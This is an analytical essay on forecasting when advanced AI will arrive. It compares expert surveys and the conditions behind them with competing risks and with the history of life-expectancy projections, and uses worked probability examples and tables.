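In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had recently published at one of the six venues and whose address could be found, about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. The project's *FAQ* compares this with a 4% response rate for a similar survey that was about 50% larger. AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation just as "the future of AI progress", to keep people from answering only because they had strong views.

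Some groups were still more likely to reply than others. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. If they made up 40% of the respondents (an invented figure), correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share to about 48% and move the date by roughly a year at most. Women were about a third less likely to respond than the average, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers, which limits any resulting error.

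A bigger concern is who gets invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because people who think AI is a dead end are less likely to become AI researchers. Publishing at an AI conference also doesn't make anyone good at forecasting, and Grace advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

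Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a 2025 forecasting exercise in which half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI describes them as junior AI professionals with views fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The 17-year gap between their median and the 2047 date isn't purely a difference of opinion, because AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that these participants were considering only cognitive tasks. They also answered at least a year later than the researchers in the 2023 survey.

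These participants' pooled predictions for AI benchmarks in 2025 were about right, but they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. That record is a reason to take their views on the next year or two seriously, but it is weaker support for their HLMI date. The researchers of 2023 could have made the same benchmark predictions and still disagreed with them about how much work remains after the benchmarks are solved.

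## Finding the assumptions behind a published date

Many published dates for advanced AI depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote them. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the spring 2026 panel survey has a heading that gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. Below the heading, the institute explains that this date assumes most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

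The condition is usually easy to find in the original source.

| Published figure | What it takes for granted | Where the condition appears |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI in 2050 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | The survey question |
| Grace and colleagues: HLMI in 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | The instructions to respondents, and the paper's abstract |
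| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Brackets after the forecast |
| Arias and colleagues: US life expectancy of 79.0 years | The death rates of 2024 persist | The method for building the table |

Each condition leaves out something different, so the way to remove it also differs.

### Multiplying out the panel's forecast

The institute ran the survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this to happen if it did. Let q be that probability and G(t) the chance of agreement by date t, given that it comes before 2100. The unconditional forecast is then

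F(t) = q × G(t).

| By | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when G reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). That is halfway between G's values of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. The upper quartile moves much further, from 2065 to the last decades of the century. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40% too.

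If q were below 50%, the unconditional median would not fall before 2100, however early the conditional median was. A panel could give a median of 2035 for AGI "if it happens" and still think it probably won't happen by 2100.

The multiplication is only approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%, and the chance of agreement by 2050, if it comes at all, at 30%, 50% and 70%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' individual products could be higher or lower, depending on which answers came from the same expert.

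| Pairing of the answers | The three experts' overall chances by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 60% with 30%, 80% with 50%, 100% with 70% | 18%, 40%, 70% | 40% |
| 60% with 50%, 80% with 30%, 100% with 70% | 30%, 24%, 70% | 30% |
| 60% with 30%, 80% with 70%, 100% with 50% | 18%, 56%, 50% | 50% |

The shortcut is exact in the first row, where the experts who are more confident that AGI will arrive also expect it sooner. Real panelists probably tend to answer this way, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. The institute could find the exact figure by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

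### A forecast of what a panel will say

The panel's question is about a majority opinion, which may form some years after the event. If panelists typically took three years to agree that AGI had arrived, a forecast of agreement in 2050 would imply arrival in 2047. A majority could also be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by 2039 the panel would have a 95% chance of recognising AGI if it existed and a 10% chance of declaring it if it didn't. The 20% chance of agreement by 2039 would then correspond to a chance x that AGI really exists, where

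95% × x + 10% × (1 − x) = 20%.

This gives x = 12%. The same error rates would raise the figure for 2100 only from 80% to 82%. The errors distort low probabilities most, because there are many more cases in which a false alarm could occur.

Forecasters also can't be sure who the panelists will be. The institute launched the panel in 2025 as a three-year project, so anyone who gives a date in the 2050s is predicting the verdict of a panel that may not exist by then.

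Similar wording had already caused a dispute in 2025. The institute's report on the panel's first surveys said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best match for what had happened.

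Two critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of the victory. In one critic's example, adapted slightly, someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 36%,

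well above their 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute scored answers by squared error, under which 36% is the best answer. Under a rule based on absolute error, the same person should answer 20%. Few people filling in a long survey would work this out, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted having misread the question.

The institute's researchers replied that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so they asked about the panel's verdict to get forecasts they could score. One of them added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the criticism did not much affect the results. Both points are fair, but the 23% is still not a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Asking forecasters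 for both their own probability and the panel's likely verdict, as a critic suggested, would have avoided the problem.

The 2026 question about AGI is better worded because it is about the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, but of agreement among the panel.

### Period, cohort and cause-deleted tables

Demographers also have to deal with omitted conditions, and they publish different life tables for different assumptions. A *period* table applies one year's death rates to a whole lifetime. A *cohort* table follows people born in the same year, using the death rates they experience at each age.

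The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains the difference between period and cohort life expectancy using the example of Tom, who was born in 1990 and turns 33 in 2023. His period life expectancy is 80 years, calculated from 2023 death rates for men his age and older. His cohort life expectancy is 84.2 years, calculated from the death rate for 33-year-olds in 2023, 34-year-olds in 2024, 35-year-olds in 2025 and so on. The cohort figure is higher because the ONS expects death rates to fall.

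ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) provides both kinds. In the agency's latest projections, a girl born in the UK in 2024 can expect to live 90.2 years and a boy 86.9. These are cohort figures, which can't be calculated from recorded deaths alone because nearly all the deaths are still to come. ONS acknowledges that cohort figures usually involve "an element of subjectivity", which is one reason official tables for past years are generally period tables. The American 79.0 is a period figure, so a newborn should expect to live longer than that if death rates fall over the coming decades.

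A forecaster who estimates the chance of AI arriving this year and applies it to every later year is in effect making a period table, which assumes that current rates will persist. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the hazard was about 10% a year until January 2029. Had he kept that rate throughout, the chance of arrival by January 2033 would have been about 54%. He gave 63% because he expected the hazard to rise. For someone who expects it to fall once growth in computing power slows, a constant rate would make the estimate too high. Most people want a cohort-style forecast, which requires a judgement about how the hazard will change.

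*Cause-deleted* tables estimate how long people would live if nobody died of a particular cause, such as heart disease. The official report *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) includes tables for 33 causes. At the death rates of those years, a newborn had a 31% chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22% chance of dying of cancer. Yet by the report's estimates, eliminating heart disease would have added just under four years to life expectancy. Most people who die of heart disease are old, and without it many would soon die of something else.

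The "no slowdown" forecast by Lifland and colleagues is a table of this kind. It gives the date when AI would arrive if there were no deliberate slowdown, which is one thing that could prevent its arrival.

### Restoring an omitted cause

To estimate what will probably happen from such a forecast, a reader has to add the cause it leaves out. Demographers call causes *competing risks* when any one of them could be the first to end the wait.

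Suppose AI arrives at a constant rate of 10% a year and governments impose a lasting halt at a constant rate of 3% a year. The two are independent, and whichever comes first rules out the other. (These are rates at an instant, like the hazards in the rule for how fast a median slips.) Something happens at a total rate of 13% a year, and 10 parts out of 13 of that are arrivals. AI therefore arrives first in 10/13, or 77%, of cases. With arrival rate a and halt rate h, the chance that AI has arrived by year t is

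a / (a + h) × (1 − e^(−(a + h)t)).

| Years from now | AI has arrived, with no halt possible | AI has arrived, with a halt possible | A halt came first | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| 10 | 63% | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| 20 | 86% | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| Eventually | 100% | 77% | 23% | 0% |

Leaving out the halt hardly changes the chance of arrival within the next five years, because there is little time for one to happen. Over twenty years, leaving it out changes the chance by 15 percentage points.

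These rates give three different medians. If a halt is impossible, the median wait is 6.9 years. If a halt is possible, the overall chance of arrival reaches 50% after 8.1 years. Among the cases where AI arrives, however, the median wait is only 5.3 years, because a halt is more likely to interrupt a long wait than a short one. The panel's 2050 is the median date if AI arrives, while the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is the median date if nobody stops it, so the gap between them isn't purely a disagreement about technology.

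The Expert Survey's condition, that science continues without major disruption, needs similar treatment. A nuclear war would clearly break it. A ban on training large models might also break it, and respondents may have interpreted the condition differently.

A reader who puts 10% on a lasting disruption that comes before HLMI should look for the date when the survey's forecast reaches 50% divided by 90%, or about 56%. That is around 2053 instead of 2047. The reader can also remove the 10% of the forecast that lay on dates up to 2027. The median then falls where the original curve reaches 60%, since

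(60% − 10%) / 90% × 90% = 50%.

That date is about 2058, eleven years after the headline.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) offers some evidence on the size of that 10%. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Many of the AI-caused catastrophes would presumably come after HLMI, too late to delay it. The original 10% therefore looks high for disasters on that scale, though a reader might add something for smaller disruptions, such as a long war over Taiwan.

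### How likely is a slowdown?

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went "as fast as is technically feasible", although its supplementary materials had earlier implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues consider this more informative than guessing at various levels of slowdown, but it means readers have to estimate any slowdown themselves.

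The project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a verified international slowdown. Its writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode. Experts on the institute's panel put the chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

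The second estimate is much higher because restricting a release is a much smaller step. A company that can't sell a model can still use it to do research, so a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist without anyone outside the company having access. The panel's definition of AGI requires it to be commercially available, so the same restriction could delay it directly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

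The competing-risks table also assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful here. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If others respond to the same evidence in the same way, a slowdown is most likely when AI is about to arrive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If nobody intervenes, the chance that AI arrives by the end of 2027 is 90% in the fast case and 10% in the slow case, so 50% overall. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that a halt prevents AI from arriving by then.

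| | Halt equally likely in both cases | Halt more likely if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt if progress is fast | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of a halt if progress is slow | 20% | 5% |
| Overall chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | 40% | 34% |
| Chance of arrival, given that no halt occurs | 50% | 43% |

In the right-hand column, learning that no halt has occurred is a sign that progress has been slow. The 43% is therefore lower than the 50% chance of arrival if nobody were to intervene. Multiplying that 50% by the 80% chance of no halt gives 40%, but the correct figure is 34%. It is safer to estimate the chance of a halt separately for each hypothesis about AI progress and then add up the results.

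*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the same distinction with an election. A forecaster might think the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. This could be because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and then continue, so the forecast doesn't show that voting for them harms the economy. A conditional forecast describes what to expect after learning that something has happened, whereas a causal forecast describes the effect of making it happen. A forecast that assumes "no slowdown" can be read either way, though the phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" suggests the causal reading.

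People can now put such questions to AI forecasting systems, which match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. Its researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test causal forecasts, according to Alexander. The game lets them reload a save, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with AI policy.

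### Choosing the condition for a decision

The right forecast depends on the decision. A government considering a slowdown needs to know how soon AI would arrive without one. Someone starting a five-year project needs the chance that AI is more than five years away, allowing for possible slowdowns, because a slowdown would give the project more time. At the rates in the competing-risks table, allowing for slowdowns raises a five-year project's chance of finishing before AI arrives only from 61% to 63%, but raises a twenty-year project's chance from 14% to 29%.

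In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of a book that takes five years to have an effect, including planning, finding a publisher, and the year or more after publication. The 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first reduces the book's value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. Writing the book is still the better choice if, when it has its effect in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as something with an immediate effect. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 numbers, which are for a different milestone, the chance of being in time was about one half, so the book would have to do about twice as much good.

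Ord says that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. The other half of the time, the delay or some other consideration makes a different option better. For example, fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, which makes immediate work more valuable.

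The 80% figure is based on the book's value being all or nothing, so a book that took effect in 2031 would count in full even if transformative AI arrived a month later. If the book's benefits were instead spread evenly over the following ten years, and ended when AI arrived, the remaining value would be closer to 60%. This estimate uses a rough curve through Ord's published figures (a 1 in 5 chance within five years, a median of 2038 and a 90% chance within 100 years).

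The author also needs the distribution *given* that the book is in time. Ord's original forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2031, so the conditional median is the date when that forecast reaches 60%, which is in the early 2040s on the same rough curve. If the book comes out in time, it will probably have a decade or more to influence people.

The book matters only if AI arrives after people have read it, so the author should write it for those cases. Ord points out that by 2035 the US will have a different president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may have built a strong chip industry. Unemployment could be in double digits, and people may have stopped listening to those who warned about AI years before. He therefore recommends being less keen on plans tailored to today's circumstances and more open to ideas that wouldn't work now. The author should likewise spend fewer pages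 on the companies and politicians of 2026, who matter most if AI arrives before anyone has read the book.

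## How mortality projections and AI forecasts have erred

Conditioning a forecast, reweighting rival forecasters and restoring an omitted cause all start from someone's original probabilities. If forecasters tend to err in one direction, a reader may want to shift those probabilities first. For most of the twentieth century, for example, demographers expected life expectancy to rise less than it did. Two demographers advised the others to forecast larger gains, but shortly afterwards the gains in Western Europe began to shrink.

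### Ceilings on life expectancy

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could ever reach, and concluded that life expectancy could not rise above 64.75 years. US life expectancy was then about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, collected the ceilings on life expectancy that experts had proposed, from Dublin's to one that Olshansky and colleagues published in 1990. Life expectancy in at least one population exceeded each ceiling, on average five years after its publication. Olshansky and colleagues had argued that life expectancy at age 50 would not exceed another 35 years unless ageing itself could be controlled. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

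The highest national life expectancy for women rose at an almost constant rate from 1840 to 2000, by nearly three months a year. Swedish women held the record in 1840 with a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2000 with almost 85. A straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in the record. Oeppen and Vaupel think experts saw each fall in mortality as a one-off, when it was part of a steady stream of improvements.

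The five-year average exaggerates how wrong the experts were, because a ceiling can only be proved too low. Even if life expectancy stays below it for 50 years, nobody can declare it correct, since life expectancy might exceed it the next year. Projections for a particular year are a fairer test because they can miss in either direction.

### Official projections and assumption drag

Official projections of life expectancy, like the proposed ceilings on it, were mostly too low. In 1997 the Japanese government forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years in 2050 for men and women combined. Japan passed that level in the early 2010s, almost forty years early. In 1999 the US Social Security Administration forecast a life expectancy of 83.9 years for American women in 2070, which was lower than Japanese women's life expectancy at the time.

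Nico Keilman's 1997 study of official forecasts in industrialised countries and Chris Shaw's 2007 study of fifty years of UK projections both found that statisticians had repeatedly underestimated how much mortality would improve. In 2001 Ronald Lee and Timothy Miller tested the Lee–Carter method, a standard way of extrapolating death rates, on earlier American data and found that it would also have underestimated the gains, though by less than the official forecasts did.

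The political scientist William Ascher called this problem "assumption drag", meaning that forecasters keep an assumption after the data have contradicted it. In the mortality projections, forecasters kept assuming that the gains were about to slow.

Assumption drag can persist even when forecasters always use the latest data. Suppose that life expectancy rises by 2.5 years a decade, but a statistics office always assumes that it will rise by one year a decade from now on. After ten years, the projection is 1.5 years too low. The office then starts again from the correct current figure but keeps the same assumed rate, so ten years later the new projection is also 1.5 years too low.

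Some revisions were abrupt. The United Nations sharply changed its life expectancy projection for Japanese women between 1999 and 2001, which Oeppen and Vaupel called encouraging. They advised basing the central forecast on the long-term trend because experts had been so short-sighted. If that trend continued, record life expectancy would reach 100 in about six decades.

### The slowdown

Oeppen and Vaupel also argued that record life expectancy would be rising more slowly if it were close to a maximum, and that it showed no such slowdown. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) followed 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. They found that average gains in life expectancy held steady until about 2005, three years after Oeppen and Vaupel's paper, and then shrank.

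| Yearly gain in life expectancy, in days | Women, 1990s | Women, 2000s | Women, 2010s | Men, 1990s | Men, 2000s | Men, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the highest life expectancy | 56 | 45 | 48 | 64 | 85 | 96 |
| Top tenth of regions | 60 | 66 | 44 | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Average of all regions | 72 | 68 | 40 | 101 | 100 | 65 |
| Bottom tenth of regions | 94 | 75 | 39 | 129 | 106 | 59 |

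In 2010, a forecaster who took the advice to follow the trend would have extended the previous decade's average gains in life expectancy and predicted that women would gain 1.9 years by 2020 and men 2.7. At the actual rates, women gained 1.1 years and men 1.8. In correcting for several decades of underestimates, the forecaster would have overestimated the gains.

In 2020 the pandemic hit some of the longest-lived regions hardest, including northern Italy, central Spain and the area around Paris. Bonnet and colleagues left the pandemic out because they wanted to measure the underlying trend. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a 2015 forecast for 2020 would still have been wrong.

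In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that gains in the longest-lived populations had been slowing since 1990. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes their conclusion that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to survive to 100. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky recalls the team's 1990 prediction that life expectancy would level off at around 85 (88 for women and 82 for men), and presents the new paper as confirmation. Oeppen and Vaupel treat the team's 1990 work as setting a limit that was later exceeded, while Olshansky treats it as a successful prediction. Oeppen and Vaupel were looking at the years left at age 50, and Olshansky at life expectancy at birth.

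*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) examines life expectancy by year of birth. In the leading country, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year between 1900 and 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, most of whom are still alive, six forecasting methods give a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. At the old pace, people born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average. In the forecasts, no cohort born by 2000 reaches that average.

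These methods may be too pessimistic, as their predecessors were. To test this, Andrade and colleagues used five of the methods to forecast lifespans for people born between 1919 and 1938, whose actual lifespans are now known. They then compared the size of the errors with the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend.

| Method | Average error for people born 1919–1938 | Gap between forecast and old trend for people born 1939–1958 | Error as a share of the gap |
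|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | 79% |
| CP-splines (smoothed death rates) | 0.4 years | 2.75 years | 13% |

Past error could therefore explain most of the slowdown in the Lee–Carter forecasts but very little of that in the CP-splines forecasts. The better evidence for a real slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which don't have to be forecast because everyone in the study is past that age. These deaths account for more than half of the slowdown in Switzerland, often the leading country. So few small children now die that there is little room for improvement. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast from now on, Swiss life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for the earlier cohorts.

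In *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*, Jdanov and Jasilionis (2024) replied to Olshansky that progress will be harder, but that forecasters should also consider what the longest-lived groups within countries have achieved. Bonnet and colleagues provide such evidence from the regions with the highest life expectancy, where women's gains held roughly steady after the 1990s and men's grew. They also recall that in the 1960s, with infectious disease nearly beaten, many people thought mortality had little further to fall, but deaths from heart disease and stroke then fell sharply.

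Camarda worked on both the regional study and the cohort forecasts, but the two find the slowdown at different ages. In the regional study, it is mostly between ages 55 and 74, where women's risk of dying fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. A slowdown at those ages could reverse, unlike one caused by running out of child deaths to prevent. The findings are compatible because the cohort forecasts compare the present with the early twentieth century, while the regional study compares it with the 1990s.

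The regional evidence for optimism is weaker than it looks. The record life expectancy that Oeppen and Vaupel plotted rose by 89 days a year, so a gain of 48 days a year for women in a top region is only about half as fast. The pace is also steady only if the leading regions are chosen afresh each year, because those that led in the 1990s slowed down. Men in the western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for life expectancy in 2005 to first in 2019. A rich part of a city can climb the ranking partly because healthy people move there, without anybody living longer.

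### AI arrival dates

The best-known early AI forecasts gave dates that were too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that within a generation researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's.

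Until AI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. A 1965 forecast that it would arrive in 2150, for example, has not yet been wrong. A list of failed arrival dates therefore contains only early ones, just as a list of life expectancy limits that have been exceeded contains only low ones, so it can't show whether forecasters tend to predict AI too early. If AI that does everything people can do arrives in 2029, most of the published medians will turn out to have been late.

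Most of the more recent arrival forecasts can't be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts said 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The question required a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems at job-interview level and quickly learn an old Atari game. If such a system appears before 2035, its arrival will fall outside the superforecasters' range.

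Their answers to other questions suggest that these dates were not firm. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive within 50 years, or by the end of 2072.

### AI capabilities and revenue

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in one or five years can overestimate or underestimate progress, and people have now scored several sets of them.

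In 2016 the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing simple Python code. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later and judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, whereas the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the task was achieved, 0 if not). A lower score is better.

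| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' answers | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.2 times nearer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |

The researchers had the overall pace about right, and shifting their dates earlier or later would have made the forecasts less accurate. They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics. Giving all 32 tasks a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the researchers' score, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right number. Levermore's method is also slightly unfair to the researchers because it rounds their probabilities down.

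The errors since then have been larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
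| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. But they aren't independent, because better language models produced all four, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than to four.

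The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with money at stake found similar errors in both directions within AI, with forecasters underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating the growth of computing power and the number of papers.

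The survey for the 2025 forecasting exercise, which 421 people answered around the start of that year, was more accurate. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was seven points too high, and the forecast of 62% for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Respondents were furthest off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

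*AI 2027* is one of the few forecasts that predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75% as more data came in. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. At 75%, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Five months of new data therefore moved the projected dates earlier by up to seven months.

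That percentage is an average of very different numbers, some of them debatable. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation was well behind. The length of coding task that AI can handle grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the group's actual model, or 66% when compared with a graph the group had drawn wrongly. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for this moved their dates based on the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

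*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 18 months of forecasts. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had come somewhat closer. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

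Todd's forecasts were among the more aggressive but were still too low. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

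The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In the 2016 survey, researchers had given AI a 10% chance of proving theorems good enough for top journals within ten years, and a 50% chance within fifty. Levermore counted that forecast in the researchers' favour in 2023, because AI couldn't yet prove such theorems.

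Striking examples like these call for caution because tasks that AI achieves early can be scored at once, while late tasks attract attention only after their forecast date has passed. Levermore avoided this problem by counting all 32 tasks. Todd's comparison is nearly as good because it covers forecasts with a fixed end date. The mathematics result, however, was included because it was remarkable.

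| Record | What it scored | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Minsky, 1960s | Arrival date | Too soon |
| 2016 expert survey (Levermore) | Arrival of narrow tasks within about six years | About right overall |
| 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | Benchmarks and a mathematics medal, within three years | Too slow |
| Survey for 2025 (Epoch AI) | Benchmarks, revenue and public concern, within one year | Benchmarks close, revenue far too low, concern too high |
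| *AI 2027* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | Benchmarks, revenue and computing power, within one year | Too fast |
| Forecasts of 2025–2026 (Todd) | Mostly benchmarks and revenue, within 18 months | Nearly all too slow |

Only the first row is about the arrival of human-level AI. Forecasters' apparent shift from expecting too much in the 1960s to expecting too little in the 2020s is therefore partly a change in what people were measuring.

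### What the two records have in common

Forecasters in both fields have tended to revise their estimate of the current level but keep their assumed rate of change. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which the previous best models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving four more problems was therefore enough to reach the score forecast for 2030. The forecast did miss, but the miss is weaker evidence about the state of AI than the percentages suggest.

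Todd describes two mistakes in his own AI forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Averaging two trends is a sensible way to handle doubt and a much milder fault than assumption drag, which some statistics offices kept up for decades.

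Ranges have been too narrow in both fields, often because each range assumes that one method is right. In the cohort forecasts by Andrade and colleagues, CP-splines gives a gain of 0.29 years per birth year, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.30. Four of the other five methods give central estimates outside that interval, so most of the uncertainty must come from the choice of method, which no single interval includes. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability for the Olympiad medal looks like the same error. A forecaster may well reach 2.3% by extrapolating from one view of how AI progresses, but they should then allow for the chance that this view is wrong.

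Nobody in either field predicted when a trend would change. In 2002, Oeppen and Vaupel had 160 years of data and did not foresee a slowdown that began three years later. They were right that the record showed no sign of slowing, but that had no bearing on when a slowdown would start.

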